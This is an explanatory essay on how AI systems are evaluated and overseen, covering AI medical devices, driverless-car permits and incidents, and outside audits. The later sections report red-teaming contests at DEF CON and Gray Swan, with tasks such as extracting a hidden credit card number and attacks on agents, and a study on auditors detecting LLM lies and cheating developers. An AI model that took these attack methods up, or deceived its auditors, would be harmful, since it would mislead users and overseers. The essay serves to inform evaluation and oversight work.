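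Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjustment for the type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance. If 4 in 100 devices with reported validation were recalled, about 10 in 100 comparable devices without it would be. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, a study of 903 AI devices, also links missing information about clinical studies to a higher chance of recall. The two samples probably overlap heavily, so the second study adds less support than one with an independent sample would.

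Neither result shows that validation prevents recalls. Lee and colleagues relied on the FDA's public summaries, which may omit tests that companies ran. Recalls also depend on how hard people look for faults. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, but their devices may also be in wider use, which gives faults more chances to appear. The health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

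### Reports from the operating room

In 2021 Acclarent added AI to TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. TruDi had been on sale for about three years by then, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters found in February 2026 that the FDA had received at least 100 such reports since the change. At least ten people were hurt between late 2021 and November 2025, and in most of these cases TruDi reportedly showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

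Both stroke patients are suing. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify that allegation. Acclarent denies the claims, and its current owner says there is no credible evidence linking TruDi or its AI to any injury.

Nobody can turn the jump from eight reports to 100 into a failure rate without knowing how many operations took place. If surgeons used the old version in 8,000 operations and the AI version in 100,000, each had one report per 1,000 operations. If they used the AI version in only 10,000, the rate rose tenfold. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and staff may report more readily after a lawsuit or a news story.

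The reports can't establish the cause of an injury either. They record that TruDi was in use, but a surgeon can damage an artery with any navigation system or without one. To find out whether the AI contributed, an investigator would need the position TruDi displayed and the instrument's true position at that moment. A comparison with similar operations done without the AI would show whether such injuries had become more common.

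The same uncertainty affects wider counts. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list, but only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The others could concern any part of the device. At least 16 reports said that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the episodes and concluded that its device had missed only one. It declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each, and an outsider can't tell from the reports who is right.

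Incident reports can still justify an investigation. Ten injuries, most involving the same alleged fault, are enough reason to demand a device's logs and the number of operations in which it was used. But the FDA has lost people who could do that work. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one specialist FDA unit were laid off or chose to leave in early 2025. The health department says it is still recruiting and applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any others.

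### What a controlled trial can measure

A trial in Sweden provides a better kind of evidence about AI in breast cancer screening. Normally, two radiologists there read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, in which researchers randomly assigned women to that standard or to screening with AI. The program sorted the scans by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. Because the assignment was random, differences in age, health or income were unlikely to explain a difference in results.

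The researchers also counted *interval cancers*, cancers that doctors diagnose after screening misses them, before the next screening or within two years. The table combines their results with the group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
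| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI found a larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, but this difference is less certain because the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set out to show that AI screening was not more than 20% worse on this measure. The upper limit of 1.18 just meets that test, but the result doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

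The rates imply that radiologists found about 339 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 77. Interval cancers fell by much less, from about 93 to 82. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have become apparent within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by closer to 77. Some of the extra cancers may have been caught several years early, which could save lives. Others may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Chance could also explain part of the gap. Longer follow-up would help distinguish these explanations.

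A review of the maker's documents would not have revealed any of this. A maker can show a regulator that its program marks known tumours on old scans, but the regulator still won't know how radiologists will respond to the marks or what happens when one fewer radiologist reads a scan. User complaints wouldn't have revealed it either, because a woman who finds a lump a year after a clear mammogram can't know whether standard reading would have caught it. Even if all 82 women in the AI group had complained, their complaints would not have shown that the number without AI would have been about 93.

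### The price of waiting

The Swedish trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022. The researchers then had to wait for interval cancers to appear, and published the result in January 2026, nearly five years after the trial began. The trial needed many women because interval cancers are rare. At the observed rates, it would have needed about 570,000 women to show, by the usual statistical standard, that the reduction in these cancers was not due to chance.

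Delaying use of the program also harms patients if it works. At the trial's rates, radiologists would find about 1,400 fewer cancers per million women screened without AI than with it, though not all of those cancers would have done harm. A company may also have replaced the tested version by the time the results come out, and they may not apply in a country where only one radiologist reads each scan.

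The trial produced useful results before the researchers had finished counting interval cancers. By 2023 it had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, and a later analysis found that 29% more cancers were detected, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). A regulator could have allowed wider use at that point, on condition that the researchers finish the count.

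Lee and colleagues propose something similar for American devices, with clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. Tinglong Dai, a co-author, said in a news release that the FDA should demand proper human studies first or "give approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work" (Optometry Times, 2025). The FDA's rules for sepsis software already require the manufacturer to watch for changes in performance, look for the causes and tell users how well the product currently works, but the authorization does not expire.

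An expiry date on clearance would require a device's maker to produce good evidence to keep it on the market. At present, the FDA needs grounds to act against a cleared device, even when the evidence about it is poor. The change matters because hospitals come to depend on a product once they have it. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of Epic's program silently and compare them, but could not because the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients.

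Monitoring without a comparison group can also mislead. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and researchers use those orders to decide who had sepsis. The program can then look more accurate because it has changed the doctors' behaviour. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by making a trial part of the release. If 40 hospitals want a program, 20 chosen at random could start now and the rest in a year. Researchers would compare deaths and time to treatment in the two groups, and no patient would have to wait five years for the program.

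The case for conditional clearance is strongest when a clinician can still catch the program's mistakes and the regulator can quickly withdraw the program. The case is weaker for a system that guides an instrument near an artery, because the first serious error may be irreversible. The maker can test much of that risk beforehand on a model skull by comparing the instrument's displayed position with its true one. The FDA would also need enough specialists to review the evidence when each clearance came up for renewal.

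## Driverless cars on public roads

California already gives driverless cars the kind of conditional permission that Lee and colleagues want for medical devices. A company tests its cars with a person at the wheel, then without one, and then opens them to customers. The state can withdraw permission at any stage. The tests take place in ordinary traffic, so they also involve pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers who never agreed to take part.

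### California's two agencies

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use the state's roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also licenses limousines and other hired cars, decides whether a company may carry passengers in driverless cars. A company needs the DMV's permit before it can apply for the CPUC's, according to *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed ruling by one of the CPUC's commissioners.

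California's DMV adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must first test with a safety driver and then without one, covering at least 50,000 miles in each phase (500,000 for heavy trucks). It can then apply for a deployment permit, which allows use outside a test programme.

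The application must include a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle and the way the company runs it are safe. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires the company to define the car's *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which it can drive itself. The company must report the past year's collisions and certify that it has tested the cars and is satisfied they are safe. The DMV may demand more information and consult outside experts, but most of the evidence comes from the applicant. A company that later wants to add a new type of road, for example, must update its safety case and drive another 25,000 test miles.

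The CPUC runs pilot programmes and deployment programmes, each with a version for cars that have a driver and one for cars that don't. According to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, companies in the deployment programmes may charge fares, and those running driverless cars must submit a plan for protecting passengers. The DMV and the CPUC both continue to review a service as it grows. After the DMV let Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, expand into more of the state, Waymo had to ask the CPUC to approve an updated passenger plan. A CPUC manager sent the agency's response in August (Huneycutt, 2026).

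Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV can also limit how many cars a company runs, and where, how fast and in what weather they drive, without suspending the whole service.

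### The federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States, but it doesn't approve new cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency investigates suspected defects afterwards.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated cars. The order dates from 2021, and its third amended version took effect on 16 June 2025, according to the Department of Transportation. A company must report a crash if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital or set off an airbag. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* lists these and other triggers. The 30-second rule stops a company from leaving out a crash because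 the system switched itself off just before the impact.

In January 2026 a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA opened an investigation because of a report filed under the order (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The order therefore alerts the agency to crashes, but it is less useful for detecting dangerous driving that hasn't yet caused one.

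### How many miles would prove a car safe

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has the same death rate r, its chance of covering n miles without a death is about e^(−rn), which is the earlier formula for rare failures applied to miles. Setting this chance at 5% gives

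n = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet that covers 275 million miles without a death has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. If one person dies along the way, the same standard requires about 435 million miles. Other goals require much more driving:

| What the company wants to show about deaths | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph |
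|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than for human drivers, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The rate is 20% better than for human drivers | 11 billion | 500 years |

California's 50,000 test miles are useful for finding common faults but far too few to estimate the rate of fatal crashes. A car 100 times as deadly as a human driver would have a 95% chance of covering that distance without killing anyone.

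More testing before public use can't close the gap. A company could drive 275 million miles on a private track, but the track would lack the drunk drivers, badly marked roadworks and running children that make real streets dangerous. Simulation is cheap, but its results depend on how well the programmers have modelled other people's behaviour. In tests on public roads, a safety driver prevents some of the crashes that the test is meant to count. After each major software change, it is also unclear whether the miles driven with earlier versions are still valid evidence.

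Companies can cover the necessary distance by carrying customers. A fleet of 3,000 taxis, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover 275 million miles in about two and a half years. However, the public would bear the risk during that time, before it has been measured.

Injuries and minor crashes are far more common than deaths, so companies can learn about a driverless car's safety from them sooner. Companies can also test a specific dangerous situation on a track as often as they like.

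### What Cruise's car did

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC authorised Waymo and Cruise, which was owned by General Motors, to run paid driverless services. On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car.

The Cruise car braked, but it ran over the woman and stopped. Its software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling out of traffic. The car started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour, before it stopped with her still underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

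Pulling over after a minor crash is usually sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another collision. It was the wrong response here because the software had lost track of the woman. Engineers could have found this fault with a dummy on a closed track, but only if they had thought to test what the car does after hitting someone thrown into its path by another vehicle. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to change how they respond after a collision.

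### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise met state and federal officials the next day. Senior staff already knew that the car had dragged the woman, but nobody from Cruise mentioned it aloud. The company said it had played the full video for the DMV. The DMV said it saw the video only up to the car's first stop and learned of the second movement from another agency. It obtained the full video on 13 October.

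The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had planned to show officials the video without describing the dragging, and that connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to government, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. But the connection problems can't explain why Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

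On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver. It said that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC suspended Cruise's driverless passenger service the same day. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. Two days later it stopped driverless operations across the country. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business that December.

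The software fault injured one woman and could have injured others. The omission delayed the DMV's discovery of the fault by ten days, while other Cruise cars with the same fault stayed on the road. It also left officials unable to trust the company's account of any other crash, and a software update could not restore that trust. The evidence for a permit comes mainly from the applicant, so a regulator that can't rely on the applicant has little basis for renewing the permit.

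The DMV stopped a dangerous system within 11 days of seeing the full video. That was quick compared with Rotterdam, but the decision depended on one piece of evidence that Cruise controlled.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the prompt. The crash-reporting order hadn't required Waymo to report the incident because the car hit nobody.

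In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that in certain circumstances its cars stopped or slowed for a school bus as they should, then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The faulty software began with a release on 20 August 2025 and ended with one on 5 November, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. An approval granted before August could not have covered this fault, but a company can rent a bus and test each new release before sending it to the fleet.

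The school district in Austin, Texas, used cameras on its buses to document 19 cases of Waymo cars passing them illegally. It asked Waymo to stop operating while children were traveling to and from school. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in writing whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its software fixes were sufficient and refused to suspend service.

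Waymo announced the recall on 5 December and filed it five days later. It covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. Waymo owned the whole fleet and told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on 17 November, so no car had to go to a garage.

But the violations continued. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* lists one on 1 December, two weeks after the update was complete. The NTSB is investigating others from January 2026, including one involving a bus on a special-needs route.

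On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post summarising the filing, adds that schools in Atlanta recorded six violations and that NHTSA has kept the total confidential. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

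As with the TruDi reports, outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from these incidents. To show with 95% confidence that its cars now wrongly pass fewer than one bus in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation. It could run many of these encounters on a closed course, with no children present.

### The freeway ban

Waymo had driven on California's freeways for years before it offered public rides there in November 2025. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and the next day one tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all state freeways on 11 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt in the construction zone, but that the DMV saw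 an "imminent hazard" because similar incidents had occurred on 18 May.

The ban is narrower than Cruise's suspension. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo still carries passengers on ordinary streets and plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. The regulator acted before any construction worker was hit, which is the best argument for monitoring near misses as well as crashes. But the ban took almost six months and a second set of incidents, because the corrections and restrictions after the first set hadn't been enough.

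### Are Waymo's cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo's crash record is much better than these incidents might suggest. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, covers its driverless trips in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The study compares Waymo's crashes per mile with rates for human drivers in the same areas, which the researchers estimated from police records and traffic data.

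Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. They had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. Even a 39% reduction would be a large improvement. The study is probably also the basis for the company's claim, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), that it has "twelve times fewer" injury crashes involving pedestrians.

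The human crash rates are the least certain part of the comparison. People don't report every crash to the police, so the researchers raised the human rates, using a federal estimate that about a third of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, a 92% reduction would still be about 88%. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers and older cars, so the study doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, careful person in a new car.

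The study covers too few miles to reliably compare the fleet's death rate with that of human drivers. Human drivers at the 2016 benchmark rate would cause about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, and the fleet had driven about a fifth of the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. The data also end before the August 2025 software release and before Waymo opened its freeway service. Because the study counts crashes, it leaves out incidents in which a car passes a school bus without hitting a child.

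Both sets of evidence can be right, because a driverless car may be much safer than a human driver on most trips but less safe near a school bus.

### Bystanders who never agreed

Passengers choose to ride in a Waymo, but a child crossing in front of a school bus or a construction worker on Highway 101 has not chosen to share the road with one. People can normally refuse to join a medical trial or leave it later, but they can only leave a road test by staying off the roads.

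Individual consent can't be the standard, because one objector could then keep every new vehicle off the street. People already share roads with learner drivers without having individually agreed to it. The usual answer is that they consent collectively, through governments that set the rules and can change them. It therefore matters which government decides. California's permit rules require a company to give local authorities written notice of the roads it will use, the hours and the starting date, but the company doesn't need their agreement.

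Some cities want control over driverless cars as well as notice. KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles* describes local officials and ride-hail drivers, who want to protect their jobs as well as their safety, asking the CPUC to hand control to local leaders. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that San Diego transport officials renewed the demand after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station. Local control would bring decisions closer to the people at risk, but differing city rules could keep safer cars out of places that need them.

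Delaying driverless cars can also lead to deaths. Suppose driverless taxis could replace human drivers for a billion miles. With human drivers, about 11 people would die, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Keeping the taxis off the road would lead to five or six more deaths if they are half as deadly as human drivers, while allowing them would lead to about 11 more if they are twice as deadly. Kalra and David Groves argued against waiting in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In most of the futures they modelled, allowing the cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer, partly because cars improve with use.

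Kalra's earlier calculation shows that, in practice, nobody can know on the first day that a car is 10% safer. That uncertainty is a reason to start with a small fleet rather than wait for proof, which can only come from driving. Even cars twice as deadly as human drivers would cause only about 0.1 extra deaths over 10 million miles.

The argument that driverless cars save lives also relies on averages. If Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians but often drive into roadworks, road workers may be worse off even though pedestrians are safer. Compensation after an injury is a poor substitute for being able to keep the cars away. California now lets emergency officials close an area to driverless cars during an incident, and companies must order their fleets out within two minutes. Austin's school district could only ask for something similar during the hours when children board buses.

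## Outside audits, bounties and public test events

Outsiders caught Waymo's cars passing school buses partly because the buses already carried cameras. Most AI faults leave no such record, so an outsider has to design a test, get access to the system and persuade somebody to act on the result.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known outside audit of AI, tested programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its program as Face++. The audit used the access that any software developer could get.

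In two photograph collections that researchers already used to test face software, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a program could do badly on darker faces and still get a good overall score. Buolamwini and Gebru instead gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers compared the lighter half of the scale with the darker half.

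The table gives the share of faces each program got wrong in 2017. The last column comes from a second test in August 2018.

| | All faces | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
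| Amazon | – | – | – | – | – | 31.4% |
| Kairos | – | – | – | – | – | 22.5% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the people in the photographs but accounted for at least 61% of each program's errors. A buyer who saw only the overall error rates would have missed this disparity.

The African portraits tended to be less sharp than the Nordic ones, which might have explained the gap. *Gender Shades* therefore also analyses South Africa on its own, where the pictures were of comparable quality and skin types varied most. Microsoft's program made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 24% of darker-skinned women. The researchers labelled everyone as male or female from names, titles and appearance, so the audit can't show how the programs treated transgender people. Posed portraits are also easier to classify than snapshots, so error rates in ordinary use were probably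 higher.

### What naming the companies did

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the three companies their paper, with the company names removed, in December 2017. The press named the companies about seven weeks later. Security researchers give software makers a similar grace period before publishing a flaw.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos. The three companies named in the first audit had all released new versions, and their error rates for darker women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos made no mistakes on lighter men but were about as bad on darker women as the named companies had been a year earlier.

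This is good evidence that publicity can get a fault corrected, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's programs in 2017, so those programs may also have improved from a worse start. The stronger evidence is that IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced their updates. They also couldn't have trained their programs on the test collection, because the researchers had not yet shared it with any company.

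The second test mattered as much as the first. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker women on its own version of the test, counting only the answers in which its program was more than 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini found an error rate of 17%. Similarly, someone other than Waymo has to check the repair it announced for its school-bus fault.

The correction was also narrow. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST tested 189 face-recognition programs on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. When IBM set out to build a more varied collection of faces, it took photographs from the website Flickr without the consent of the people in them. A company under public pressure has most reason to improve the published number, and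 may harm other people in doing so.

### Twitter's bounty

A bounty pays outsiders to look for faults of their own choosing, whereas an audit covers only what a few researchers choose to look for. In 2021 Twitter offered a bounty for faults in its photo-cropping program, which users had accused of favouring white faces. Twitter's own study had already confirmed that the program treated groups unequally, and in May the company had begun showing photographs uncropped.

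The contest ran from 30 July to 6 August and was open to anyone with an account at HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for security flaws, according to Twitter (2021). Bias is harder to score than a security flaw, which a hacker can often prove by breaking in. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* explains that the company gave different numbers of points to different kinds of harm, and judged both the code and each entrant's argument for why the harm mattered.

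The winner compared altered versions of faces and showed that the program tended to prefer slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned ones. Other entrants found that it rarely picked out people with white hair in a group, favoured English over Arabic script in memes, and preferred emojis with lighter skin. The best argument for bounties is that entrants found harms missing from Twitter's earlier work, including several of these and others affecting veterans and religious groups.

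AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment but objected that Twitter had opened a relatively unimportant program, which outsiders could already test by posting pictures from a dummy account. The program that ranks posts would have been a more serious target. The five winners shared $7,000, which is not much for skilled work.

Twitter had started to retire the cropping program before the contest opened, so the bounty didn't cause the main correction. Twitter did say that it would use the contest's scoring system in its internal risk assessments. The results identify faults in the program, but they don't show how many users each fault affected or rule out faults that nobody submitted.

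### The DEF CON test

In August 2023, the hacker convention DEF CON in Las Vegas hosted a much larger exercise in *red-teaming*, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested language models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The White House supported the event.

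According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, contestants had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, which included making a model get a sum wrong, invent a place or reveal a hidden credit card number. When contestants thought a conversation had succeeded, they submitted it to graders and won points if the graders agreed. The top three each received a graphics card worth $4,500.

The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, count 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which graders accepted 2,702. That is 42%, although the slides themselves put the rate at 45%. Success varied widely by task, according to ITPro Today:

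| What the model had to be led into | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|
| Faulty mathematics | 76% |
| False geography | 61% |
| False statements about the law | 45% |
| Inconsistent answers from overcorrecting for bias | 40% |
| Calling one group of people less valuable than another | 24% |
| Excusing human rights violations | 20% |

The percentages measure how often graders agreed with contestants, so the first row doesn't mean that the models got three-quarters of their sums wrong. If a model got one sum in 20 wrong, and contestants kept asking until they saw an error and then submitted only that one, the success rate would be 100%. Agreement also depends partly on how easy a success is to recognise. A wrong sum is obvious, but people can argue about whether an answer excuses an abuse.

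The contestants also divided their attention unevenly. They held 2,350 conversations about the credit card number but only 275 about false information on citizens' rights, which could cause someone to miss out on voting or a tax refund. With less than two and a half minutes per task, nobody could have found a harm that develops over weeks of use.

The most useful finding was that the models often accepted a false assumption in an ordinary question and elaborated on it, whereas one well-known hacking trick failed all 580 times contestants tried it. When a contestant asked about the effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it isn't, a chatbot described the country's "large reserves of high-quality iron ore". A company that tested only for clever attacks would miss this problem. The organisers' report, reprinted in part in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village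 Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), warns that innocent users may mislead a model in the same way by accident.

The organisers published their results in April 2024, almost eight months after the event, according to Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024). They also released the conversations, but didn't label which company's model had produced each one. Some companies had entered research models with little safety training, and others finished products with extra filters. A reader therefore can't use the results to rank the companies or to tell whether any of them fixed its model's faults. The DEF CON data put little pressure on any company, unlike Gender Shades, which had pressured three companies by naming them.

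### From single failures to evidence

Participants in DEF CON's 2024 event had to do more than produce one bad answer, which proves only that a model can fail. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the event as less flashy than the 2023 one and closer to a realistic evaluation. The organisers used one open model, OLMo, and deliberately made claims in its documentation that it could not meet. Participants had to find where it fell short. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 people prepared 200 "flaw reports" and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

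A stated claim gives testers something to disprove. If a developer claims in its documentation that a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, a tester who sends 200 would expect it to answer about two. A single answer would be consistent with the claim, but if the model answers 30, the claim is almost certainly false. The developer can repeat the test after making changes.

The largest recent exercise took place in March and April 2025. The security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, invited the public to attack *agents*, language models that can take actions such as sending messages or using other software. Gray Swan (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts to elicit 44 harmful behaviours from 22 models, with $171,800 in prizes. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, and Gray Swan also reports that participants elicited every behaviour from every model many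 times.

A 3.4% success rate is less reassuring if an attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance, 20 attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of at least one success. Real attackers also learn from failed attempts. But the participants were trying hard to cause harm, some with great skill, so the figure doesn't show how often an ordinary user would see a model fail. Because the contestants worked from the same list of behaviours, their results can be used to compare models in a way that the DEF CON data can't, though the contest gave no prizes for harms missing from the list.

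Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for finding ways to break leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

### Who takes part

A large group of testers isn't necessarily representative. People at hacker conventions, for example, are unlikely to be living on disability benefits or to speak only Tamil. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises from late 2024 that tried to recruit more widely. The first, run with NIST, was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, false information from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide.

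The organisers of the second exercise invited the 30 highest scorers to test office software in person. This is a sensible way to find skilled attackers, but it doesn't select for people who have been harmed by a system. The third exercise, held with a Singapore government agency, tested for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. A native speaker can recognise an insult or a stereotype that an English-speaking tester would miss, so this exercise addressed recognition as well as exposure. It also gave the agency data for building new tests.

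A public test event can have aims other than measurement. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) treats public participation partly as a way to make people more aware of how these systems might fail and to put communities' concerns at the centre. An event can achieve these aims even if its measurements are of little use to engineers.

### How much access an audit needs

The audits described so far mostly relied on queries, and Casper and colleagues argue that queries aren't enough. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what an auditor gains from three resources: access to a model's inner workings, the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, gave them different amounts of each resource and recorded how well the networks did on three tasks.

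The first task was to estimate a *fairness gap*, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The number of queries and the size of the auditing network mattered most. With larger networks, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's inner workings reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An error of 0.10 is larger than the 0.06 gap in the hiring example (30% versus 24%), so the extra queries could determine whether an auditor detects such a gap. The result makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of the outputs. It suggests that outsiders can do audits like Gender Shades, or tests with matched résumés, without seeing inside a program.

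The second task was to catch a developer who cheats by giving the auditor the model's answer to a different question. Goyal and colleagues scored this with the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor who saw only the final answers scored about 0.50, no matter how many queries they made. Adding access to the model's raw scores and then its internal layers raised the average to about 0.69. Queries can reveal a biased program, but they give little protection against a company that deceives its auditor.

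In the third task, the auditor had to tell when a large language model was lying. With 3,000 transcripts but no view of the model's internal layers, auditors scored 0.90 on average. With only 100 transcripts and a view of one layer, they scored 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they scored 0.98. Seeing more layers barely improved the scores. Auditors could use this result when negotiating access, because a company might agree to share one layer but not the whole model.

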